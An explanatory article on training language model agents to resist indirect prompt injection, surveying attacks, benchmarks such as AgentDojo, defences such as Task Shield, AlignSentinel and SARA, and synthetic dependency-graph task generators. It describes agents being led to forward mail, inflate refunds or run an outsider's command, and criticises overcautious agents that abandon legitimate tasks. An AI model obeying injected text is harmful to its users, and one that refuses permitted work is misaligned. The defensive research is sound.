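# Training language model agents to resist misaligned instructions with synthetic data that encodes task dependencies

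## Agents, tool outputs and injected instructions

A language model agent is a language model that works on a user's task by calling tools, such as a browser, an email client or a calendar, and reading the text they return. People other than the user, such as email senders, website owners and commenters, write much of that text, and some of it contains instructions. The agent must follow some of these instructions to finish the task, but it must ignore others because outsiders can use them to turn the agent against the user. One way to teach a model the difference is to train it on synthetic tasks, made up by a program or another model, whose steps depend on one another, with off-task instructions planted in the text the agent reads. This approach has no settled name. It combines research on generating multi-step tool-use tasks, mostly to make agents more capable, with research on defending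 agents against attack.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, which *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out in a form that later work has largely kept. At step $t$ the model produces an action $a_t$ from its context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which holds every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far. The action may be a tool call, which does something in the outside world and returns a new observation, or a piece of reasoning, which changes nothing outside but joins the context and so affects later actions. The early tools were simple. For question answering, *ReAct* gave the model three commands, to search for a Wikipedia page, to look up a string in it and to submit an answer.

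Agents now have more tools, but the loop is much the same. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the context starts with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and the user's request. Tool calls and tool outputs then alternate until the model writes a final answer. The full sequence is called a trajectory. The agent succeeds if the state of the world at the end passes a check, whatever the agent claims in its final answer.

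Suppose a user asks her agent to register her for a conference and add it to her calendar. The agent submits the registration form, and the tool output contains a message from the organisers that they have emailed her a code, which must be entered to complete the registration. The user never mentioned a code, but the agent has to find it in her inbox and enter it before moving on to the calendar. The same page also has a comment from a stranger telling AI agents to forward the user's mail to him, and a notice from the organisers encouraging visitors to change their profile picture. Forwarding the mail would harm the user. Changing the picture would be harmless, but she did not ask for it and the registration does not require it.

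Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month for text aimed at AI agents. Google found pranks and helpful guidance as well as attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

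### One stream of text

When a website passes a visitor's input to a database, the programmer can use a parameterised query, which guarantees that the database engine treats the input as data and never as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a request for approval in a CV may get it. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

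*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers usually give the model one continuous stream of tokens, with special markers dividing it into roles such as system, user, tool and the model's own reasoning. Each role carries a degree of authority. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, ranks the platform's prompt as having full authority, the developer's prompt high authority and the user's message medium authority. Tool outputs, web pages, uploaded files and even text that the user quotes in her message have none.

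But the markers are only more tokens, and the model has to learn to respect them. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to a stretch of text. Text in the style of a user registered largely as user text even when it was between tool markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers showed the least role confusion and 70% where they showed the most. This correlation does not prove that the confusion causes the agent to obey, but it fits David C's account well.

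In the conference case, the agent should enter the code even though the ranking gives tool outputs no authority. The authority must come from the user, who asked for a registration, and the agent learns from the organisers' message what registering requires. Ye and colleagues write that tool outputs "should inform but not command". Dhouib and colleagues use an almost identical message about an emailed code to make the complementary point that an agent ignoring every instruction in its tool outputs would also be flawed.

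### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides an instruction in content an agent will read while working for the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic description in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a language model was the person typing into it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages and emails, someone with no access to the system can plant text where the model is likely to find it. The attacker can put the text on a public page or in a code repository, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it into the model.

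They tried this on Bing Chat, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and on mock applications they built around GPT-4 with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. In one demonstration, the model read an incoming email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the injected text to them, so the attack spread like a computer worm. In another, the model copied part of the attack into its long-term memory and was compromised again in a later session. Bing Chat's filters blocked certain requests when a user typed them but not when they arrived in a web page. These demonstrations, on 2023 models and without success rates, show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

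OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes injections as instructions in external content that try to make the model do something the user did not ask for. This description covers the notice about the profile picture if we read the notice as addressed to the agent. Most research on defences deals with cases like the stranger's comment.

Dhouib and colleagues make assumptions about the attacker that are fairly typical of the field. The attacker controls the output of one or more tools and can insert text into it, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights, or see the model's internal calculations. The attack succeeds if it produces the outcome the attacker wanted, such as the user's mail arriving in the attacker's inbox. If the attacker wants a particular tool call, the agent has that tool, so no attack fails because a tool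 is missing. In their experiments, the attacker also writes the text without trying it on the defended model, which makes the attack static. An adaptive attacker, who keeps revising the text based on the model's responses, is harder to stop.

People often confuse injections with jailbreaks, and some attacks use techniques from both. *SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, in which untrusted text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. An attack with no such instructions to override is not an injection. For training, the most important difference is who is at fault. In a typical jailbreak, the user wants something the model should not provide, and the model can refuse the request outright. In an indirect injection, the user is honest and her request is fine. An agent that finds the stranger's comment and abandons the registration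 keeps her mail private, but it also lets the stranger block her registration with a short comment.

### Three measures, and why one is not enough

Researchers score agents on three quantities. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. Benign utility is the share of unattacked tasks that the agent completes. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.

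Take three imaginary agents, each of which attempts 100 tasks like the conference registration, once without an injection and once with one.

| Agent (invented numbers) | Benign utility | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Stops at any instruction in a tool output | 35% | 2% | 30% |
| Skips only the instructions that do not serve the task | 78% | 2% | 76% |

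The last two agents have equally good ASRs, but the one that stops at any instruction rarely forwards the mail only because it gives up as soon as it reads the organisers' message about the code. ASR doesn't measure whether an agent completes the user's task, so an agent that refused every request would have an ASR of zero.

The same thing happens with real defences, in less extreme form. Dhouib and colleagues put PromptGuard 2, a filter that scans tool outputs for attacks, in front of Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model. ASR fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but utility under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. Benign utility stayed at 84.5%, so testing the filter only on clean tasks would not have revealed the loss. With other defences, benign utility does reveal the problem. An earlier detector, which aborted the agent whenever it flagged a tool output, raised so many false alarms that it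 disrupted ordinary tasks as well.

Weak agents can also look safe. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo* that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack. They suggest this is because a model that struggles with the user's task often struggles with the attacker's too, even after falling for the injection.

Definitions of utility under attack vary slightly between papers. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task only if the agent completes it without any side effects that the attacker wanted. *RAISED* counts any task in which the agent fulfilled the user's request, so an agent that registers the user and also forwards her mail still succeeds. The unfiltered Gemma model must sometimes do both, because its figures, 39.5% and 64.0%, add up to more than 100%.

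### AgentDojo

Most of these figures come from a single test, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) calls it a standard framework in the field. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has tools that read and change a stored state, such as the contents of the inbox. Some of the user tasks already contain a small dependency. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to Slack and says that her email address is on her website, so the agent has to read the page before it can send the invitation.

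A test case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is a goal for the attacker. The workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 cases from 97 user tasks. The injected text goes into places that an outsider could realistically write to and that the agent will read while doing the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the final state to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

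Scores from different years and papers need to be compared with some care. In 2024 every model solved less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, whereas the undefended Gemma model in *RAISED* solves 84.5%. The set of cases may also differ. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs, possibly because Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark for others to extend.

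One of the 2024 experiments helps explain why someone would train the model itself. In that experiment, the agent chose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted text, and lost access to all the others. ASR dropped to 7.5%. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The method also fails when the agent cannot plan its tools in advance because one tool's output determines its next step. The conference registration has both problems, because the agent learns that it needs the inbox only after it has submitted the form, and the stranger wants access to her mail.

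### Four ways to train the model

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that some responses become more likely. Four methods appear repeatedly in research on injected instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce examples of good responses, token by token. For the conference task, an example would be a full trajectory in which the agent enters the code and ignores the comment and the notice. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 3,000 trajectories that ended in correct answers, and the smallest then outperformed a model nearly eight times its size that was only prompted.

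Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same context, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common variant, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. For example, the preferred response might fetch the code, while the rejected one forwards the mail.

Reinforcement learning does not require an example of a correct response. The agent attempts the task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. What the agent learns therefore depends heavily on how attempts are scored. If the score only penalises forwarding the mail, an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score.

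Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher picks. The teacher is often a larger model. In self-distillation, it is a copy of the student, usually one given information that the student lacks. In *RAISED*, the teacher is instead a copy whose input leaves out the injection.

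## Telling instructions that serve the task from those that do not

Anyone who builds training data from tasks like the conference registration needs a rule for deciding which of thousands of instructions the agent should follow. The usual rule is that an instruction in a tool output is aligned if it helps complete the user's task and misaligned if it doesn't, even if following it would be harmless. By this rule, the agent should enter the emailed code but ignore the stranger's comment and the notice about the profile picture.

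Researchers define these terms in different ways, though, and some attacks slip past all of the definitions.

### Task Shield: does the instruction contribute?

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a defence should check whether an instruction serves the user's tasks, rather than whether it is harmful. It defines a task instruction as any directive in a message that someone could act on, including the user's requests, the agent's own plans and tool calls, and directives in tool outputs. Each instruction has a level, in the order system, user, assistant, tool. This order comes from OpenAI's *Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which also uses the terms "aligned" and "misaligned".

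Next comes a relation between two instructions. Given the conversation history $H$, an instruction $e$ contributes to an earlier instruction $t$ if it helps to achieve the goal of $t$:

$$\text{ContributesTo}(e, t \mid H) = \text{True}$$

The history matters here. Searching the inbox does nothing for a conference registration until the organisers' message about the code has appeared.

An instruction from below the user's level then meets the alignment condition if it contributes to at least one thing the user asked for. With $E_u(H)$ as the set of the user's instructions so far, the condition is

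$$\exists\, t \in E_u(H) : \text{ContributesTo}(e, t \mid H) = \text{True}$$

Fetching the code contributes to the registration and not to the calendar entry, but contributing to one of them is enough. A conversation is task-aligned when every instruction at the assistant's level meets this condition. Tool outputs don't have to meet it, so the stranger's comment can be in the agent's context without breaking alignment, as long as the agent's own plans and tool calls don't act on it.

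Jia, Qin and colleagues turned this into a defence called Task Shield, in which a language model checks each message. The checker extracts every directive, including nested ones, and states any dependencies between them. It then scores how much each directive $e_i$ contributes to each user instruction $t_j$, giving a number $c_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. If the user wants to book a meeting room, a call that checks which rooms are free scores high. If she wants to share a budget and the agent doesn't know where the file is, a search of recent files scores in the middle because it is a reasonable attempt. Task Shield adds up the scores, $C_i = \sum_j c_{ij}$, and treats the directive as misaligned only if the total is zero or below a small threshold. It blocks misaligned tool calls. It leaves misaligned directives in tool outputs but adds a warning and a reminder of what the user asked for.

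The scoring prompt is stricter than the definition. It tells the checker to give zero to directives that are "prominently unnecessary" and to intermediate steps that the checker cannot justify as necessary. Suppose the conference page suggests checking the calendar for clashes before registering. This would help the user, so it arguably contributes under the definition. But she can register without it, so the checker might well score it zero. It is easier to label a step that a later step needs than one that merely helps.

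Task Shield cut GPT-4o's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 47.69% to 2.07% against the strongest of three static attacks. Utility rose from 50.08% to 69.79% under attack, and from 69.07% to 73.20% without an attack. Repeating the user's request gave higher utility without an attack, 84.54%, but left the attack success rate at 27.82%. These results are now mostly of historical interest. They date from December 2024 and come from one benchmark, one family of models and one trial per task. Jia, Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their checker is open to adaptive attacks because it is a language model.

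Task Shield monitors the agent from outside and involves no training. For future work, Jia, Qin and colleagues suggest using the same concept to generate synthetic training data that "captures diverse task dependencies and misalignment scenarios". Whoever generates a task already knows which steps it needs, so no checker would have to guess them.

### AlignSentinel: three classes

Many detectors treat any instruction in a tool output as an attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant whose grammar tool returns advice to simplify complex sentences. A detector that flags this advice blocks the help the user wanted.

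Tool outputs fall into three classes, depending on how they relate to the higher-priority instruction, usually the user's request. A tool output is misaligned if it contains an instruction meant to override the user's task, and aligned if it contains one consistent with the task. The third class, "non-instruction", is text that neither reinforces nor contradicts the request, which in practice is mostly plain information.

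AlignSentinel detects the class from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. The model computes these weights in $L$ layers with $H$ attention heads each, so each pair of tokens, one from the tool output and one from the user's request, has $L \times H$ weights. In the better of two versions, a small neural network turns each pair's weights into features, AlignSentinel averages the features over all pairs, and a final layer picks the class. The other version averages the raw weights first, which takes less computation but loses detail. Jia, Wang and colleagues observed that the model tends to attend less to the user's request when it processes text with a misaligned instruction, and the method relies on this difference.

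The detectors were trained and tested on a new benchmark written by GPT-4o, because existing benchmarks contained almost no aligned instructions. It covers eight domains, including coding, shopping and messaging, with ten agents in each. Each agent has about 400 tool outputs, of which 200 contain misaligned instructions, 100 contain aligned instructions and 100 contain no instruction. In each domain, the detectors were trained on eight agents and tested on the other two.

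On this benchmark, a detector raises a false alarm when it marks an aligned or purely informational tool output as misaligned. DataSentinel, an earlier detector, did this for 48% of such outputs in the entertainment domain and 46% in the language domain, but for 6% or less in the other six. Half of the harmless outputs contain an aligned instruction, so a detector that flagged all of those and none of the others would have a 50% false alarm rate. PromptGuard 2 raised no false alarms but missed 70% to 100% of attacks. AlignSentinel kept both error rates at or below 1% in every domain. In a separate comparison of three models, its average error rates reached 3% for false alarms and 5% for missed attacks.

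This success may have little to do with alignment. A rival detector from Chen and colleagues reads only the tool output, not the user's request. After training on the same data, it made no measurable errors in four of the eight domains, and at worst it missed 17% of the attacks. Whether an instruction is aligned depends on the task, so a detector that can't see the task should struggle unless the wording alone reveals the answer. The published examples suggest that it often does. One aligned tool output lists shoe coupons and recommends trying them at checkout, while a misaligned one asks for help with a resale scam. Neither of the aligned examples contains a step that the task requires, whereas the organisers' message does.

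Most of AlignSentinel's remaining mistakes confuse aligned instructions with plain information. Jia, Wang and colleagues consider this less serious, because a detector lets both through. But the same mistake could make an agent fail its task. If the agent treats the organisers' message as information and never enters the code, the user is not registered.

### Contradicting the task, or merely not helping

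Both definitions class the code as aligned, but they differ on the profile picture. Changing the picture doesn't help complete the registration, so the notice is misaligned under Task Shield. Under AlignSentinel, the notice is hard to classify. It isn't misaligned, because it doesn't try to override the registration. It might be aligned, in the weak sense that the agent can do both things without conflict. It might instead fall in the non-instruction class, because it neither reinforces nor contradicts the request, even though it is obviously an instruction.

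The stranger's comment is a bigger problem for a definition based on overriding because, read literally, the comment adds a task without overriding anything. An agent can forward the user's mail and still register her.

Jia, Wang and colleagues presumably don't want this result, and the labels in their data follow a broader rule than their definition. They label one tool output misaligned in which a correct answer about shopping promotions is followed by a question about what expensive items people nearby have put on their wish lists. The added question doesn't contradict the user's request. It is misaligned because the user didn't ask for it and it doesn't help with what she did ask for. This is the rule Task Shield uses.

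It therefore seems better to label an instruction in the training data as misaligned whenever it fails to contribute to the task. But this puts a pointless suggestion in the same class as an instruction to steal, and a model that sees many misaligned instructions of this kind and few aligned ones may learn to ignore instructions that serve the task.

### Four separate tests

Some of the confusion arises because people call an instruction "misaligned" based on any of four different tests: who wrote it, whether it is harmful, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether the user authorised it. In the conference example, these tests give different results.

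| Instruction | Author | Harmful? | Relevant? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the emailed code | Organisers | No | Yes, registration needs it | Yes, as part of registering |
| Forward the user's mail | Stranger | Yes | No | No |
| Change the profile picture | Organisers | No | No | No |

The organisers wrote two of the three instructions, but the agent should follow only one of those two, so it cannot decide whether to follow an instruction solely by who wrote it.

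A harm test would let the agent change the picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user asks for the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and a line in the footer directs assistants to add instructions and costs for every other dish. Although the line looks innocent, an agent that follows it makes the user pay for output she didn't want, reveals more than she asked about, and leaves her unable to predict what it will do. A harm test can also flag actions the user requested, such as paying an invoice, because they look risky. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about security systems. It describes filtering out malicious text, without limiting the agent's authority, as treating the symptom.

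Relevance is a better test, but an attacker can write something relevant. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has said that the platform's order record determines the refund, and the record supports $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim for $1,074.99. The agent must read this evidence, which is plainly relevant, but the buyer's right to describe the damage doesn't extend to setting the refund.

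Zhang and colleagues therefore define an injection attack as outside content, whether a command or a statement, that attempts to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation, not an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. Their benchmark also requires a harmful outcome, so it would not count the notice about the profile picture as an attack, although Task Shield would class it as misaligned.

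Authorisation is harder to apply than it sounds, because the user never mentioned the code. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) handles this with a distinction between filling in an authorised task and expanding it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the report's file name from a search, and that fills in the task. If the search result also asks for a copy to go to an outside address, obeying would expand the task. In the paper's notation, where $c$ is a tool call, $O$ a tool output and $U$ the user's request,

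$$\text{Induced}(c, O) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c)$$

A tool call isn't permitted just because a tool output prompted it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) similarly holds that outside content may guide the agent through the task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it.

SARA, the defence in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, applies the distinction to each tool call. It first uses only the user's request to derive a contract listing the permitted operations and their scope. Once a tool output has suggested an action, every later call with real side effects must pass three checks. Its goal must fall within the contract, the objects it depends on must come from earlier permitted calls, and each argument, such as a recipient or an amount, must have its own support. SARA kept the success rate of static attacks at or below 0.63% on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark that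 *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced for more dynamic tasks.

Such a test can easily reject an aligned instruction by mistake, as one of SARA's rules shows. If a value first appears as part of a suggested action, SARA doesn't count it as supported when it appears again in a later tool output, so an attacker can't create support by planting an address in two places. But if the organisers' email both gives the code and tells the reader to enter it, a strict reading of the rule would leave the code without support, and SARA would reject a step that the registration needs.

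### When the user says "do what the email asks"

Jia, Qin and colleagues include an example in which a user asks an agent to complete the tasks on her to-do list. A tool returns a list with two items, paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. Both contribute to the user's request because she asked for whatever is on the list, but so would an item that an attacker had added. The ContributesTo relation can therefore exclude fewer instructions when the user leaves more of the decision to the agent's sources.

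*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes cases where a user tells the agent to carry out any instruction it finds in some outside content, because she has then delegated the decision to whoever wrote it. It covers cases where the content supplies only details and her request still limits the action's type, target or effect. Zhang and colleagues go further and have the user's request name the source that settles each disputed decision. They concede that context can set limits the user did not state, but the agent may be unable to verify those limits when it has to decide.

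*AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences with adaptive attacks, reports that the attack success rate rises sharply when the user's request leaves details or actions to be determined by content an attacker can influence. This happens even with strong filters, because an attacker can present the malicious text as information the task needs.

A delegated task in the training data needs some limit, because without one there is no correct response to train. If the user says only "Do what Maria's email asks," the agent has nothing to check a strange request against. If the user says "Pay the invoice Maria sent, up to the amount in our contract," the agent can reject an invoice whose total has been altered to exceed that amount.

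### The right tool with the wrong recipient

In one of Jia, Qin and colleagues' examples of misalignment, the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent sends it to Bob. The agent uses the right tool, but the call does not serve the request because the recipient is wrong. Task Shield's checker is told to compare the call's arguments with the request and give a score of zero if they don't match.

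This case is easy because the user named Alice. In many tasks the agent has to look up the recipient or work out the amount, and an attacker can interfere with what it finds. Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of this sort, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Each attack changes a decision that the user's task already requires, without adding a new task. To get the inflated refund, the attacker can request the larger sum, cite a false policy, predict bad consequences, claim that the system won't accept less, reinterpret the number in the record or misstate what the record authorises.

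Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. Limiting which tools and arguments the agent may use only reduced this to 15.4%, because the harmful call uses a tool that the task needs and takes its values from what the agent reads. Another defence, which detects and removes injected text, cut the success rate of attacks that state the attacker's goal outright from 15.0% to 2.4%, but that of false claims about the current state of affairs only fell from 18.6% to 12.1%. The detector presumably misses these claims because they read like ordinary data.

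*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about system design. Limiting the agent to what the user intended can stop an injected export during a summarising task, but an attack that alters details inside an authorised action also requires a check on where those details came from. A training example that rewards the agent only for choosing the right tool would miss the same problem, so it must also require the right arguments.

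### A useful step that goes too far

Suppose the conference site does not complete the registration until the user lets its app read all her contacts. Granting this permission would help to register her, and the site requires it, so the step passes both Task Shield's definition and its stricter prompt. Yet few people who ask an agent to register them for a conference intend to share all their contacts.

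*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies browser agents that grant access because of text injected into a page. It judges each action by whether the user's task authorised every detail of it, and includes cases where the action differs from an authorised one in a single field. By this standard, permission to sign up for a service doesn't extend to a different set of data.

An overly literal standard also causes problems, because users rarely list every step. *AgentTracer* (2026) tries to avoid them by adding supporting operations to the steps the user named, without widening the scope of the task. It lets outside content fill a gap only where the user explicitly authorised the source for that purpose. Looking up the code would probably count as a supporting operation, but sharing the contacts should not.

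When a step is necessary but unauthorised, the sensible response is for the agent to stop and ask the user. The labels "follow" and "ignore" do not cover this response, so whoever makes the training data would have to add a third label.

### Forged data

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what the agent reads into three parts. $I$ is the instructions from the developer and user. $D_T$ is trusted data that the tool itself generates, such as the sender's address on an email. $D_U$ is untrusted data, such as the body of the email, and this is where the attacker adds his text $D_A$. In an ordinary injection, the model responds as though his text belonged to the instructions:

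$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In agent data injection, it responds as though his text belonged to the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with information the attacker chose. In one demonstration, users told coding agents to apply a fix only if it came from a project's maintainer. An outsider posted a comment that the agents mistook for a maintainer's, and they ran the outsider's command. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

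Choi and colleagues added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and tested GPT-5.2 on them and on 935 ordinary injections. Without any extra defence, the ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, a lower rate than Task Shield achieved with GPT-4o in 2024. The forged-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. A defence that checks whether the agent's actions align with the user's request lowered this only to 45.4%, because the actions did align. Another defence, which tracks where every value comes from, stopped all 108 attacks but reduced benign utility from 86.5% to 36.5%.

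In the conference case, an attacker might make the agent believe that the organisers have sent a second email with a different date. The agent then registers the user, enters the code and puts the wrong day in her calendar. Every step serves her task, and the attack contains no instruction to label as misaligned. Choi and colleagues suggest also training models to separate trusted from untrusted data. The training examples would have to teach the agent who supplied each piece of data, which labels on instructions do not record.

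## How synthetic tasks represent dependencies between steps

Several research groups have built generators that create tasks whose steps depend on one another. The generators usually represent each task as a dependency graph, where the nodes are steps or tools and an arrow shows that one step needs something from another.

Most of these groups train agents to get better at long tasks, not to resist misaligned instructions. Their tasks contain no planted instructions, and their tests measure only how many tasks agents complete. Dhouib and colleagues' generator for *RAISED* is an exception because it also produces versions of its tasks that contain an injection.

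### Five kinds of dependency

In the simplest kind of dependency, one step returns a value, such as a date or an order number, and a later step uses it as an argument. In another kind, the agent finds or creates an object and then acts on it, as when it looks up the latest event in a calendar and deletes it. The agent has to keep track of which event it found, so copying text is not enough.

A step can depend on an earlier one without taking its output as input. The later step may work only after the earlier one has changed something in the environment. For example, a search for the organisers' email finds nothing until the agent has submitted the form. An earlier result may also determine which step comes next. Finally, an error may require a recovery step that wasn't in the plan, such as asking for a customer's name and postcode after a search by email address fails.

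Researchers have different names for dependencies on values, objects and states. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls them value, object and state edges. *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud, 2026) calls them parameter, entity-anchor and state-transition dependencies. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides dependencies more coarsely into data flow, where one call passes a parameter to another, and control flow, where one call is a logical premise of another.

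The conference registration contains all five kinds of dependency if we add a site that may turn out to be full and a code that may expire.

| Arrow | Kind | What the later step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conference page → add the calendar entry | Value | The date |
| Submit the form → search the inbox | State | An email that the organisers send only after the form |
| Search the inbox → open the email | Object | The right message among many |
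| Open the email → enter the code | Value | The code |
| Submit the form → enter the code | Object | The pending registration that the code completes |
| Enter the code → add the calendar entry | Condition | Confirmation that the user has a place |
| Enter an expired code → request a new one | Recovery | The error message |

The stranger's comment and the notice about the profile picture are on the same page, but no arrow leads from either to a step required for registration. This is the main reason to think that training on dependent tasks might help agents resist misaligned instructions.

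A graph without loops represents values, objects and states better than conditions. For tasks with branches and loops, *AgentOmnia* has a language model write a program that solves the task, and derives the task description from the program. Of its 52,361 tasks, 45,855 come from graphs, only 2,204 come from programs, and the other 4,302 are planning and optimisation problems.

### From a graph of tools to a request

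*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, illustrates the usual procedure. It has nearly 2,000 simulated environments, each with a database and, on average, more than ten tools. In each environment, a language model judges how the tools relate and gives each arrow between them a weight. The weight is 3 if one tool's input must come from the other's output, as when an agent must create an order before looking up its details by order number. It is 2 if the input could also come from elsewhere, and 1 if neither tool supplies the other's input.

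These weights reflect only whether one tool supplies input to another. Submitting the conference form supplies no input to an inbox search, so the two tools count as independent, even though the search is useless until the agent has submitted the form. A graph with a separate type of arrow for changes of state, like AgentOmnia's, can include this dependency.

*Agent-World* then takes a random walk through the graph, with a preference for heavier arrows. If the probabilities are simply proportional to the weights, the chance of moving from tool $i$ to tool $j$ is

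$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

If a tool has one successor of weight 3, two of weight 2 and seven of weight 1, the weights total 14. The walk then follows the strict dependency about 21% of the time and moves to an unrelated tool half the time.

Shi and colleagues argue that random walks on tool graphs drift towards the simple tools that dominate the graphs. They also measured dependencies in three existing tool-use datasets, ToolLLM, ToolACE and Nemotron. In over 90% of samples, the longest chain of dependent calls had a length of two or less. The average trajectory had between 0.08 and 0.31 dependent pairs of calls, compared with 4.26 in data they generated by planning paths around tools that change something. A language model counted the dependencies, but on a sample of 200 it nearly always agreed with at least one of two human experts. ToolLLM's tools allow long chains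 that its trajectories rarely use, so a shortage of suitable tools doesn't explain its result.

*AgentOmnia* relies less on chance. It searches the graph depth-first for long chains, starting from tools that depend on no others or that many others depend on, and adds some random walks for variety. It then combines several chains with a few scattered tools. It connects these with "virtual" nodes, which represent work that the agent must do itself because no tool does it, such as comparing two values or filtering a list.

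*Agent-World* then turns the set of tools from either method into a task. It fills in the tools' arguments, using earlier outputs where there is a dependency and values from the database elsewhere. A language model removes redundant calls and drafts a request. The system runs the calls one by one in a sandbox, and the model uses the results to revise the request and write a reference answer. The request must not mention the tools or the structure of the database, because an agent could then follow it step by step. In the conference example, the request might be "Register me and put the date in my calendar", with no mention of an inbox or a code.

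### Checking that the task needs the dependency

*Agent-World* next has an agent attempt the task five times, and keeps the task if at least two attempts reach a consistent answer. This removes many impossible tasks, but it doesn't show that the task requires the intended dependency. If the request gave the date of the conference, the agent could add the calendar entry without reading the page, and the task would be even more likely to pass.

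Agent-World's method of making tasks harder may add to the problem. It lengthens the walk and raises the chance of following weak and independent arrows, so that the next step is less obvious. The harder tasks may therefore have fewer strict dependencies per step. This is fine for training general ability but unhelpful to someone who wants to know exactly which steps a task requires.

*AgentOmnia* checks whether the request, the calls and the resulting changes agree. The request can omit searches and other auxiliary calls, but it must state or imply every core operation. The system rejects a task if its reference calls serve a different objective or modify an unrelated object. Scoring is based on outcomes, so the agent may use different calls from the reference.

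He and colleagues build the dependency into the task before anyone writes a request. Their agents operate simulated phone apps by looking at screenshots and tapping. Each multi-goal task is a small program made of two to four simpler ones, and the system connects an output to an input only if both have the same meaning. For example, it won't use the body of a note as a phone number, even though both are text. The system runs the program to check that it works, and a language model rejects programs that no user would plausibly ask for.

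The request and the completion check both come from this program. In one task, the agent reads the name and remarks of a meeting, creates a note with the name as its title and the remarks as its body, and pins it. The request gives only the location of the remarks, so the agent has to look at the meeting before it can write the note. The check compares the final state with what the program produced, so a note with the wrong body fails.

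A cruder test that would work for any of these pipelines is to hide the earlier step's output and check that the agent can no longer complete the task.

The 1,376 multi-goal tasks that He and colleagues generated are mostly about values.

| Link between goals | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Value (8 tasks also have an object link) | Read a train's departure time, find the alarms set for that time and send their notes to someone | 934 |
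| Object only | Rename a file, then move it to a folder | 244 |
| State | Switch the unit for wind speed, then read a city's wind speed | 3 |
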